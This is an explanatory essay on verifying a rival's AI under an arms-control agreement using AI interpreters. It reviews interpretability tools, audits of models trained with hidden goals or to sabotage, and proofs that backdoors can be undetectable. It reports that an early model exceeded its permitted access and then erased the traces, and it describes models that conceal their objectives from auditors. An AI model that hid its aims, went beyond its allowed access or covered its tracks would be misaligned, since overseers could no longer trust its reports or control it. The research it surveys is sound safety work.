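# Relying on AI interpreters to inspect a rival's neural network

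## What an AI interpreter is and why a rival would want one

An AI interpreter is an AI system that examines another neural network and reports what it computes or what goals it has. Rival states might want one because an arms control agreement covering AI would be hard to verify. Suppose two states agree not to deploy any AI built to disable the other's defences, such as its radar or missile warning, and to hand over their models for inspection before deploying them. The inspectors would receive a file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether the system would one day attack a radar station. Inspecting a missile is easier because inspectors can measure the airframe and count the launchers.

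The inspecting state is the side that wants assurance, and the inspected state is the side that built the neural network being inspected, called the target model. Under a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. No state has yet carried out such an inspection.

### Why the numbers do not show the aim

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by its own weight for that number, adds up the products and passes the sum on if it is positive. A unit with weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8 that receives 1, 0 and 2 passes on 0.5 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.1. For a whole layer, engineers write h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b a list of fixed offsets, f a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and h the list of outgoing numbers, which the next layer receives. A large language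 model can have hundreds of billions of weights, which stay the same from one use to the next. The numbers in h are called activations. They exist only while the network processes an input, and they vary with the input.

A training program, not a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent. If the network comes to have an aim, the aim is a by-product of these shifts, and no entry in the file of weights labels it. A concept is usually spread over many units, each of which usually takes part in many other concepts. Comparing one file with another helps little, because swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the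 file but not what the network computes. A little further training may also barely alter the file yet add a behaviour that appears only on one rare input.

The inspecting state would have the network's weights, which determine everything the network will do. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can compute the network's output for any input. But the inspectors lack a way to work out the network's aims from the weights. The legibility gap is the difference between what a network's weights determine and what an inspector can learn from them.

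An inspector with black-box access, meaning access only to inputs and outputs, can question the model and put it through simulated crises. These tests are worth doing, but they cover very few of the possible inputs. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different twenty-token messages. A model with a hidden objective, an aim that shapes its behaviour and that it does not disclose when asked, might act on that aim in response to only a handful of them. A state that meant to cheat could train its model to behave well until a message contained a particular code, which inspectors would have almost no chance of finding.

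White-box access adds the weights and activations. Inspectors can then record what happens inside the network, change it, and see how the output changes. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described a hypothetical experiment of this kind in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An AI might misbehave only when it has concluded that a situation is real, and check for inconsistencies in order to recognise a test. If testers can find how the network represents the conclusion that the checks have passed, they can induce that state artificially and see whether the forbidden behaviour follows. They no longer need to build a perfect simulation or guess a code, but they still have to find the right representation among all the others, so much of the legibility gap remains.

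### What an interpreter would do, and how it could go wrong

Human researchers can run such experiments by hand, but a large network has far too much internal structure for them to work through before a treaty deadline. An AI interpreter could propose hypotheses, test them and discard the ones that fail much faster than people can. It might be an investigator agent, which is a language model given tools and instructed to find out what is wrong with a target model, or it might be something much more limited.

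The need for secrecy gives states another reason to want an AI interpreter. Anyone who copies an AI's weights can run the system, study it for weaknesses or build on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by an Oxford-led team of Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less safe. The paper calls this the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. A human inspector would leave with some knowledge of the rival's weights, whereas an AI interpreter could work inside a sealed facility and release only one line of text. The two states could then erase the interpreter together.

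That line of text can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a verdict of "clean" on a model that has a prohibited objective, and it leaves the inspecting state open to an attack it believes it has ruled out. A false alarm is a verdict of "prohibited objective" on a model that has none. The inspecting state then accuses a state that complied, which may end the agreement or give the accuser a pretext for leaving. Neither error rate means much without the other, since a useless interpreter that returned "prohibited objective" for every model would never issue a false clearance.

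A verdict of "clean" is harder to support than a verdict of "hostile" because it claims that a hostile aim is absent. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. A single reproducible demonstration that the target model attacks radar stations would show that it is not clean. If a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the interpreter may have looked in the wrong places.

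Inspection then depends on whether the tool can read the network and whether either side can trust what it reports. Even an interpreter that was always right would give no assurance to a government that had no way of knowing it was right. An interpreter capable enough to read a large network is probably a large network too, and checking its weights for whether it will report honestly is just as hard as reading the target network. The rival may have built the interpreter, contributed to it as a partner, or tampered with it. The rival may also have trained the target model so that a particular interpreter misreads it.

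### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes partly from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Rational players defect in the ordinary one-round game. The outcome can change if the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and no program with a different text can take advantage of it, but if the copies differ by even one character, both defect. A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

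Writers on advanced AI took this up as a model of how very capable systems, or the states behind them, might make binding deals without goodwill. Marcellino, in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the "source code" of such a system will probably be a neural network, which does not lend itself to formal proof, so it is far from clear that the necessary computation is feasible. One reader replied that AIs late in a period of rapid self-improvement might no longer be built that way. That may be true, but a state that wanted to inspect its rival's model now would be looking at a neural network. An interpreter takes the place of the missing proof, but it only supplies evidence with some rate of error, whereas a proof would establish what the other system will do.

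In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman discussed how international competition could lead a country to launch an unsafe AI because it fears falling behind. He argued that if a delay of a year or two would avert a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, every government would gain from the delay. Governments may still fail to agree because they do not see the risk, or do not believe that the other side sees it. Shulman wanted researchers to develop what he called "mind reading for AIs", and he pointed to Collin Burns's work on finding patterns inside a network that track whether a statement is true. If researchers could probe an AI's motivations and discover that it planned to seize power at the first opportunity, governments would have something definite to coordinate around. He expected that each government would then have more reason to hold back, and would think the other more likely to do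 so, because both could see the same danger.

He also saw a weakness in this. As safety measures improve and tests stop finding bad behaviour, the remaining risk may fall to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and people tend to round that down to zero and go ahead. More time would at least let the two sides set up mutual transparency and respond to each other's conduct step by step.

Shulman was discussing a danger common to all governments, an AI that turns on its makers. His case is easier than that of the two states with their radar stations because both governments in his example want to know the truth about the AI, while a state that has secretly built a weapon wants the inspection to fail. The difference also affects his technical argument. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that punishing an AI whenever a lie detector catches it might produce a better liar. Shulman answered that developers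 control the training and can reward an AI for producing evidence of its own bad intentions, a pressure that no human conspiracy has had to withstand. An inspecting state lacks that control, because the rival trained the network and could have rewarded concealment instead. Unless the agreement allows the inspectors to train a copy of the target model further, they can only examine the network as the rival trained it.

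### What existing verification proposals check

Researchers who study how states could verify agreements on AI mostly propose checking hardware and the computations that run on it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation of a model is authentic. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or verify the chips' rough locations from how quickly they respond to servers around the world. To check for forbidden training, a verifier could re-run part of a data centre's declared work on machines that both sides trust.

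They suggest that an ideal agreement might permit an AI only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They judge the present understanding of AI safety too immature for that, so they focus on computing power and use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for danger. It is a poor stand-in for the two states in the example because it doesn't show a model's aims. A model trained to attack radar stations and one trained to defend them could use the same number of chips for the same number of days.

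Authentic evaluation is the goal closest to inspecting a rival's model. Scher and Thiergart propose running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and exposes neither party's secrets. The same hardware could confirm that the model under examination is the one in use. An interpreter would need both the protected environment and this confirmation, but existing chips may not be secure against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart add that even with perfect security, evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems, because the science of evaluation is young. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of their work, the capabilities of AI systems are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

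In their 2024 paper, Scher and Thiergart briefly mention an AI inspector, a "mutually trusted AI system" that would evaluate models and confirm complex properties without revealing anything else. They say that this depends on favourable developments in AI. Most of the difficulty is in getting the two sides to trust such a system. They also consider training AIs to refuse to violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years' work but perhaps extremely hard for later ones. Such training is a poor safeguard between rivals because the inspected state holds its own model's weights, and MIRI notes that no existing defence stops a determined attacker with the weights from getting round the training.

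Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rate verifiability for AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after the same five years. Proving which computations a data centre ran shows which file of weights it used, but not the purpose of the model in that file. One appendix to the report covers model evaluation, including the problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. Another discusses who oversees the evaluators when an evaluation must preserve secrets.

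*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete claims that another country can check, whether through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. The statement that a data centre contains 5,000 chips is already a claim of this kind, but both states would have to accept a testing procedure before they could check a statement that a model has no aim of disabling the other's defences. An AI interpreter is a candidate for that procedure.

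Diplomacy has not come near this point. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two sides are to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule governs how armed forces use their systems, so an inspector could not confirm compliance from a model's weights alone.

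## How today's AI interpreters read a network, and how well

AI companies already use AI interpreters to examine their own models before releasing them. An interpreter usually has tools that turn the target model's activations into readable output, such as a list of words or a sentence, and an investigator agent that decides where to apply those tools and interprets the results. Nobody has tried to make these models hard to read, but a rival might do so with its own, so an inspecting state should expect the same tools to succeed less often.

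### Investigator agents

An investigator agent writes a hypothesis about the target model and calls a tool to test it, perhaps by sending the target a message or requesting a readout of its activations. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the agent reads. The agent then keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis, and repeats these steps until it writes its report.

In July 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests of three such agents on models in which its researchers had planted a problem. One agent, an investigator, had to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret, using conversation with the model, readings of its internals and a search of its training data. In one run the readings suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent tested this and confirmed it. The agent found the underlying goal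 in 13 per cent of attempts. Because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and added a loop to pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Another agent received a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and wrote a test to measure how often a model does it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. A few subtle or rare behaviours accounted for most of the failures. The last agent held hundreds of conversations with a target model, looking for anything worrying. It elicited seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

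Inspecting a rival's model most resembles the investigator's task, because nobody tells the inspectors what the hidden goal is. Running copies in parallel helps, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one correct answer about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75), but someone would still have to pick it out of ten reports. The target in this test always had a hidden goal, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one. Anthropic also used the same test to develop the agent and to score it.

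Anthropic had earlier given the same challenge to teams of human researchers. The agents had some of the same weaknesses as the human auditors and others of their own, such as losing track of what they had established during a long investigation. Their one clear advantage is that a fresh copy can repeat the challenge without knowing the answer, unlike a person who has already learned it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, compared an agent working alone with an agent and a person working together. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions as controls. The agent tested only the models' behaviour, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average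 scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. This was an easy case, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them mentioned its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning. If a sealed interpreter released only one line of text, no person could check the transcripts for evidence missing from the summary.

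### Lenses, features and gradients

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the activations in its last layer by a table called the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens multiplies the activations h of an earlier layer by the same table:

scores = W_U h

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would favour if its computation stopped there. The method works badly in early layers, perhaps because the network stores information there in a different format from the last layer's.

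Gurnee and colleagues introduced a correction for this, the Jacobian lens, in their 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in each activation at a given layer alters the last layer's activations, at the same point in the text and at later points, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer. An inspector computes J h, rescales it and multiplies it by W_U. The words at the top of the resulting list are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point, even if it never says them in this conversation.

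In a model trained to satisfy the biased systems that scored it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it had not before. Shulman imagined a similar experiment, in which testers change whether a network represents a situation as real. The lens reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concluded that the lens is useful but limited, and that its main use is generating hypotheses during an audit.

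Sparse autoencoders deal with the fact that each unit takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the target's activations from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern, each a is its strength, and b is a fixed offset. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. The texts that activate a feature often have something in common, which suggests a label for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published in November, describes how researchers automate the labelling. One language model reads the texts and proposes a label, such as "code that reads and writes files". Another uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. If the predictions correlate well with the real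 activations, the label is kept. If not, the search for a better one continues.

A lens or a feature label can show that information is present at some point in a network, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it. Gradient attribution measures what an answer depends on. Suppose the target must answer yes or no, and let Δ be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The derivative ∂Δ/∂e is the rate at which Δ changes as the numbers e that represent one input token change, and its size is that token's importance. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the derivatives for all the tokens at once. Relevance patching also works backwards from the answer, but it modifies the backward pass so that the result better reflects how much each part of the input contributed.

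### Interpreters that answer in words

Somebody still has to make sense of lists of tokens and features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by further training a copy of the model it was to read. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder the researchers take the oracle's own activation h and add an activation v from the target, scaled to the same length:

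h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ means the length of h. The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone they specified; answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive; and predicting the words just before or after those whose activations it received. Training took only 90 hours on one advanced chip for a model with 70 billion weights.

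The researchers then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Each of twenty models hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals. On models that followed coded instructions and hid them, it scored 59 per cent against 52. But another trick, which needed no internal access, was to start a message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. In places this did as well as or better than the earlier methods of reading internals, and on one of the three kinds of secret it also beat the oracle.

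Oracles are also unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle often guessed wrong and usually gave an answer even when it had little information, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce invention and vagueness. The changes made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

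An oracle might also reconstruct the text the target was processing and guess from that, a shortcut called text inversion. An inspector would then learn nothing that was not already in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which three models with the same base but different secret words processed identical text. An interpreter reading their activations gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain. Barez and colleagues nevertheless describe shortcuts of this kind as severe and prevalent in existing interpreters, so a good score does not by itself prove that an interpreter has read anything hidden.

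The interpreter in that test was a natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced in May 2026. It has two models that are trained together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so a description scores well when it preserves the information in the activation. The method is attractive because it doesn't need correct descriptions to train on, and nobody knows what those would be.

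Anthropic tested the new method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. In earlier experiments with the same game, internal tools helped auditors win by leading them to the training data that had caused the habits. A rival might withhold that data or hand over a cleaned version. Without the training data, an auditing agent using the new method found the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for an agent using other internal tools. This is evidence that an interpreter can read a motive from activations, though most attempts failed.

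The descriptions can also be false. Some mention phrases that were never in the text, which is easy to check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

Inspectors who have an earlier version of a model can do better by running both versions on the same text, subtracting the earlier version's activations from the finished version's, and reading the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared several interpreters on models given bad habits by further training. Both oracles and natural-language autoencoders scored well above questioning alone, but on average a simpler technique that needs no trained interpreter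 beat both. A rival would have to hand over the earlier version too, and the inspectors would have to believe it was clean.

### What looking inside adds to good questioning

An interpreter that does well partly because its target is talkative may fail on a rival's model, because the rival can train the model to give fluent but false answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested how well an agent could find biases planted in models. When the agent could only question a model, its success correlated strongly with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (0.79, where 1 would be perfect). Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find some biases, but one tool made it less successful at finding age bias.

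In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two sources of evidence. They trained 720 small language models, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule. Every input had ten fields, and the rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. Depending on the scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or break a safety policy. For example, a model might break the policy only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

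The researchers taught a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, taught a third no explanations, and taught a third to give confident explanations based on fields that their real rule ignored. The policy-breaking model above, for instance, might cite the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request.

An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. In some runs it also received the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs. In others it received the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". One language model worked out a rule from this material and another applied it. Both stayed the same throughout, so only the extra information could change the accuracy. The average accuracies, in per cent, were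 as follows.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

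When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any internal tool. When its explanations were false or missing, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. The margins of error were about two points either way. A program with no internal access, which assumed the rule was a decision tree and searched for trees that fitted the ten decisions, scored 78.5 per cent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as internal access, but a state inspecting a rival's model would not know what kind of rule it used.

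Relevance patching gave a larger advantage when the agent had fewer decisions to work from. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about 10 points for models with false or missing explanations. It was much better at showing which fields a rule used than at recovering the exact thresholds. When rules used four fields and the models gave no explanations, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing.

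Zhong and colleagues then examined what each tool was measuring. After controlling for a field's identity and value, they found that whether the field was part of the rule explained more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores. For the logit lens, it explained about 2 per cent, while the field's identity alone explained 47 per cent. The lens picked up the subject under discussion, such as the car's brand, whether or not the brand affected the decision. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tried 78 variants and gained another one or two points, but found no new source of information inside the network.

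Their paper also proves a limit on what internal access can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it, and W the output of an internal tool. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always sees X as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X). In words, I is the average amount by which the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's next decision for someone who already knows everything else. If I is 0.005 (in natural units of information), internal access can add at most 5 percentage points, since √0.0025 = 0.05. If the tool repeats only what questioning has revealed, I is zero and it adds nothing. The reason is that a tool can improve a prediction only by changing the probability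 of "yes". A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can move that probability on average.

A tool can add more when a model's own explanation is false, so internal access matters most for a model whose builder trained it to mislead. But the bound is on average accuracy, and the inspecting state cares about rare cases. If a model attacks radar stations on one input in a million, a predictor that misses every attack can still be right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

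### Results from newer and larger models

The models in *Pando* had about two billion weights, and their rules were artificial. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system uses an AI agent to look for odd behaviour in a model, edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

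The researchers then showed a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6 per cent of the cases where there was one.

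Anthropic has relied on these tools to audit its strongest models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found passages where the descriptions mentioned a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output had done so. In the other case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exceeded its permitted access and then removed the traces, and the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In a post about their negative result, Karvonen and colleagues note that most such case studies lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the internal readings contributed. They still consider the tools valuable, since no other method gives evidence about internal states, but they would treat causal claims based on them as only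 suggestive.

For an inspecting state, the mention of a grader is more promising than the Mythos case, because nothing in the visible text would have raised the suspicion. An investigator agent could follow up this lead by changing the prompt or the activations and watching what the model does. The Mythos case is weaker evidence that reading internals helps, since removing the traces of a break-in already looks like concealment.

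Barez and colleagues take a similar view of the whole field, classing automated findings as weak evidence until people or causal experiments confirm them. They warn that an interpreter with a systematic fault will repeat it across everything it examines. They rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception. The only approach they rate highly on this measure is working out a network's complete causal mechanism, which has so far succeeded mainly in small, controlled settings.

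## Whether a more capable interpreter would close the gap

Today's interpreters miss many hidden objectives, even in models that nobody trained to resist them. An optimist could reply that AI is improving quickly and that a far more capable interpreter will succeed where these fail. That argument needs four premises:

1. The target model's weights fix its objective, so the information is in the file.
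2. Some feasible computation can extract it.
3. Interpreters improve at least as fast as target models become harder to read.
4. An interpreter can report its finding in a form that people can check.

If all four were true, the inspecting state would only have to wait for a better interpreter.

### Whether the weights fix an objective

A network's weights fix how it responds to every input, but its objective is a pattern in those responses that can differ between settings. The same language model may protect a power station's computers under one set of standing instructions and attack them under another. Because its objective depends on its instructions and tools as well as its weights, a state could hand over a harmless combination for inspection and change the instructions later. A model's behavior might also depend on outside information, for example if it queries a remote server to check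 whether a message is genuine. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) excludes such systems from its analysis of hidden triggers because guarding against them means controlling the model's outside connections.

More than one objective may fit the same model. Suppose a model attacks radar stations whenever a certain general orders it to. Its aim may be to destroy radar or to obey the general, and the difference would show only if the general ordered something else. The model might also have no stable aim, just a collection of habits. A perfect interpreter would then return a long list of habits, and the inspectors would have to decide whether they amounted to a prohibited objective.

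The two states could avoid much of this difficulty by prohibiting conduct rather than objectives. The agreement could define the situations it covers, each with its own instructions, tools and messages, and ban any model that would launch an unprovoked attack on the other side's defences in any of them. The model's weights determine whether it would do so, even if it has no single objective. But the agreement may cover more situations than any computer could try, so the inspectors would need a way to check the model without testing each one.

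### Whether a feasible computation could find it

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, gives some support to Marcellino's doubt about computing what a rival's network will do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a network can have hidden behaviours that no efficient examiner can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

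They imagined a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, in this case loan applications to approve or refuse. The company plants a backdoor. Anyone with its secret key can alter any application very slightly and get it approved. The bank's examiner, D, outputs 1 if it judges that a model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

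|Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| is negligible

An efficient examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A negligible difference is too small to detect with any feasible number of tests. The examiner therefore flags clean models about as often as backdoored ones. The definition covers every efficient examiner, including AI systems that nobody has built yet.

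One version of the theorem applies to every kind of model, but only when examiners have black-box access. Without the key, these examiners cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Another version covers examiners who also have the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network, with at most one hidden layer between input and output.

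The hidden behaviour in the theorem is a switch that changes a classifier's answer. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, or that a state could hide a lasting aim in a large language model, which has many layers and learns in a different way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that later researchers extended the white-box guarantee to some language models, but their method is still far from practical. Even the models without backdoors in that work have to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and two states could refuse to accept models built that way. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 versions. Someone without the key can find altered inputs that work better than those the key provides, so an examiner could find a fault in the classifier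 without being able to tell whether anyone had planted it.

Their own theorem covers deeper networks that meet three restrictions on their design and inputs. It shows that even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether such a network is backdoored. If half the models are clean and half backdoored, the examiner can be right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time, where ε measures how far the two groups differ statistically. If ε is 0.02, that is 51 per cent. Someone who holds the backdoor's secret can find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which might help disguise a threat from a sensor system. That is a weakness in perception, which is very different from a plan to attack radar stations. Clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would not prove that anybody cheated.

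Ordinary training gives a cheat less protection. Many of the hidden triggers researchers study in language models come from poisoned training data, in which some examples contain the trigger and a label that teaches the unwanted response. Kaneko proved that a rule installed only through such labels cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Training that teaches the rule to the target model can also teach it to an examiner's copy, using no more examples than the builder needed. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

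However, the examiner needs examples of the trigger, and an inspecting state starts with none unless a defector or an earlier incident supplies them. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule, not discovering that the model has one. It also does not cover cases where a builder writes the rule into the weights by some means other than labels.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no feasible method can therefore find every hidden behaviour in every network. A method that fails on the special networks in the theorems might still work well on the large language models that states would inspect, but this remains an open question. The bound in *Pando* implies that such a method would help only if it extracted something that questioning had not already revealed.

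Goldwasser and colleagues also considered making a backdoor harmless without detecting it, for example by adding random noise to each input. The defender needs some idea of how large the secret alterations are, and a builder who knows about the noise can prepare for it. This approach suits a bank that runs its own classifier better than an inspecting state, because the rival runs the target model and could leave the noise out.

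### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in late 2026, so the assumptions behind the 2022 theorem need another look. One of its white-box versions assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, are hard to solve. In November, Anthropic shared with cryptographers an attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The attack needs a large quantum computer. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard systems.

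The theorem relies on lattices without this extra structure. CIRG reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on these lattices, and that its other results strengthened the case for their security. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) also says the unstructured problems apparently remain unbroken. The lattice assumption therefore appears intact.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The black-box version of the theorem can use any secure digital signature system, so breaking one would not refute it. The other white-box version assumes that it is hard to find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large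 random network. Neither announcement mentions that problem.

Goldwasser argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026), and by that reasoning the lattice assumption deserves slightly more trust than before. But a state may not know when an assumption has failed. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, and a rival's researchers could make a similar discovery and tell nobody. A state that had secretly solved the lattice problem might detect a backdoor that its builder thought perfectly hidden. Solving it would not help against the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because those are proven undetectable no matter what the examiner can compute.

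### Whether interpreters will improve faster than their targets

The optimist's best evidence is that AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to correct ten faults in small language models. Each team worked on one fault, such as deception or flattery. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

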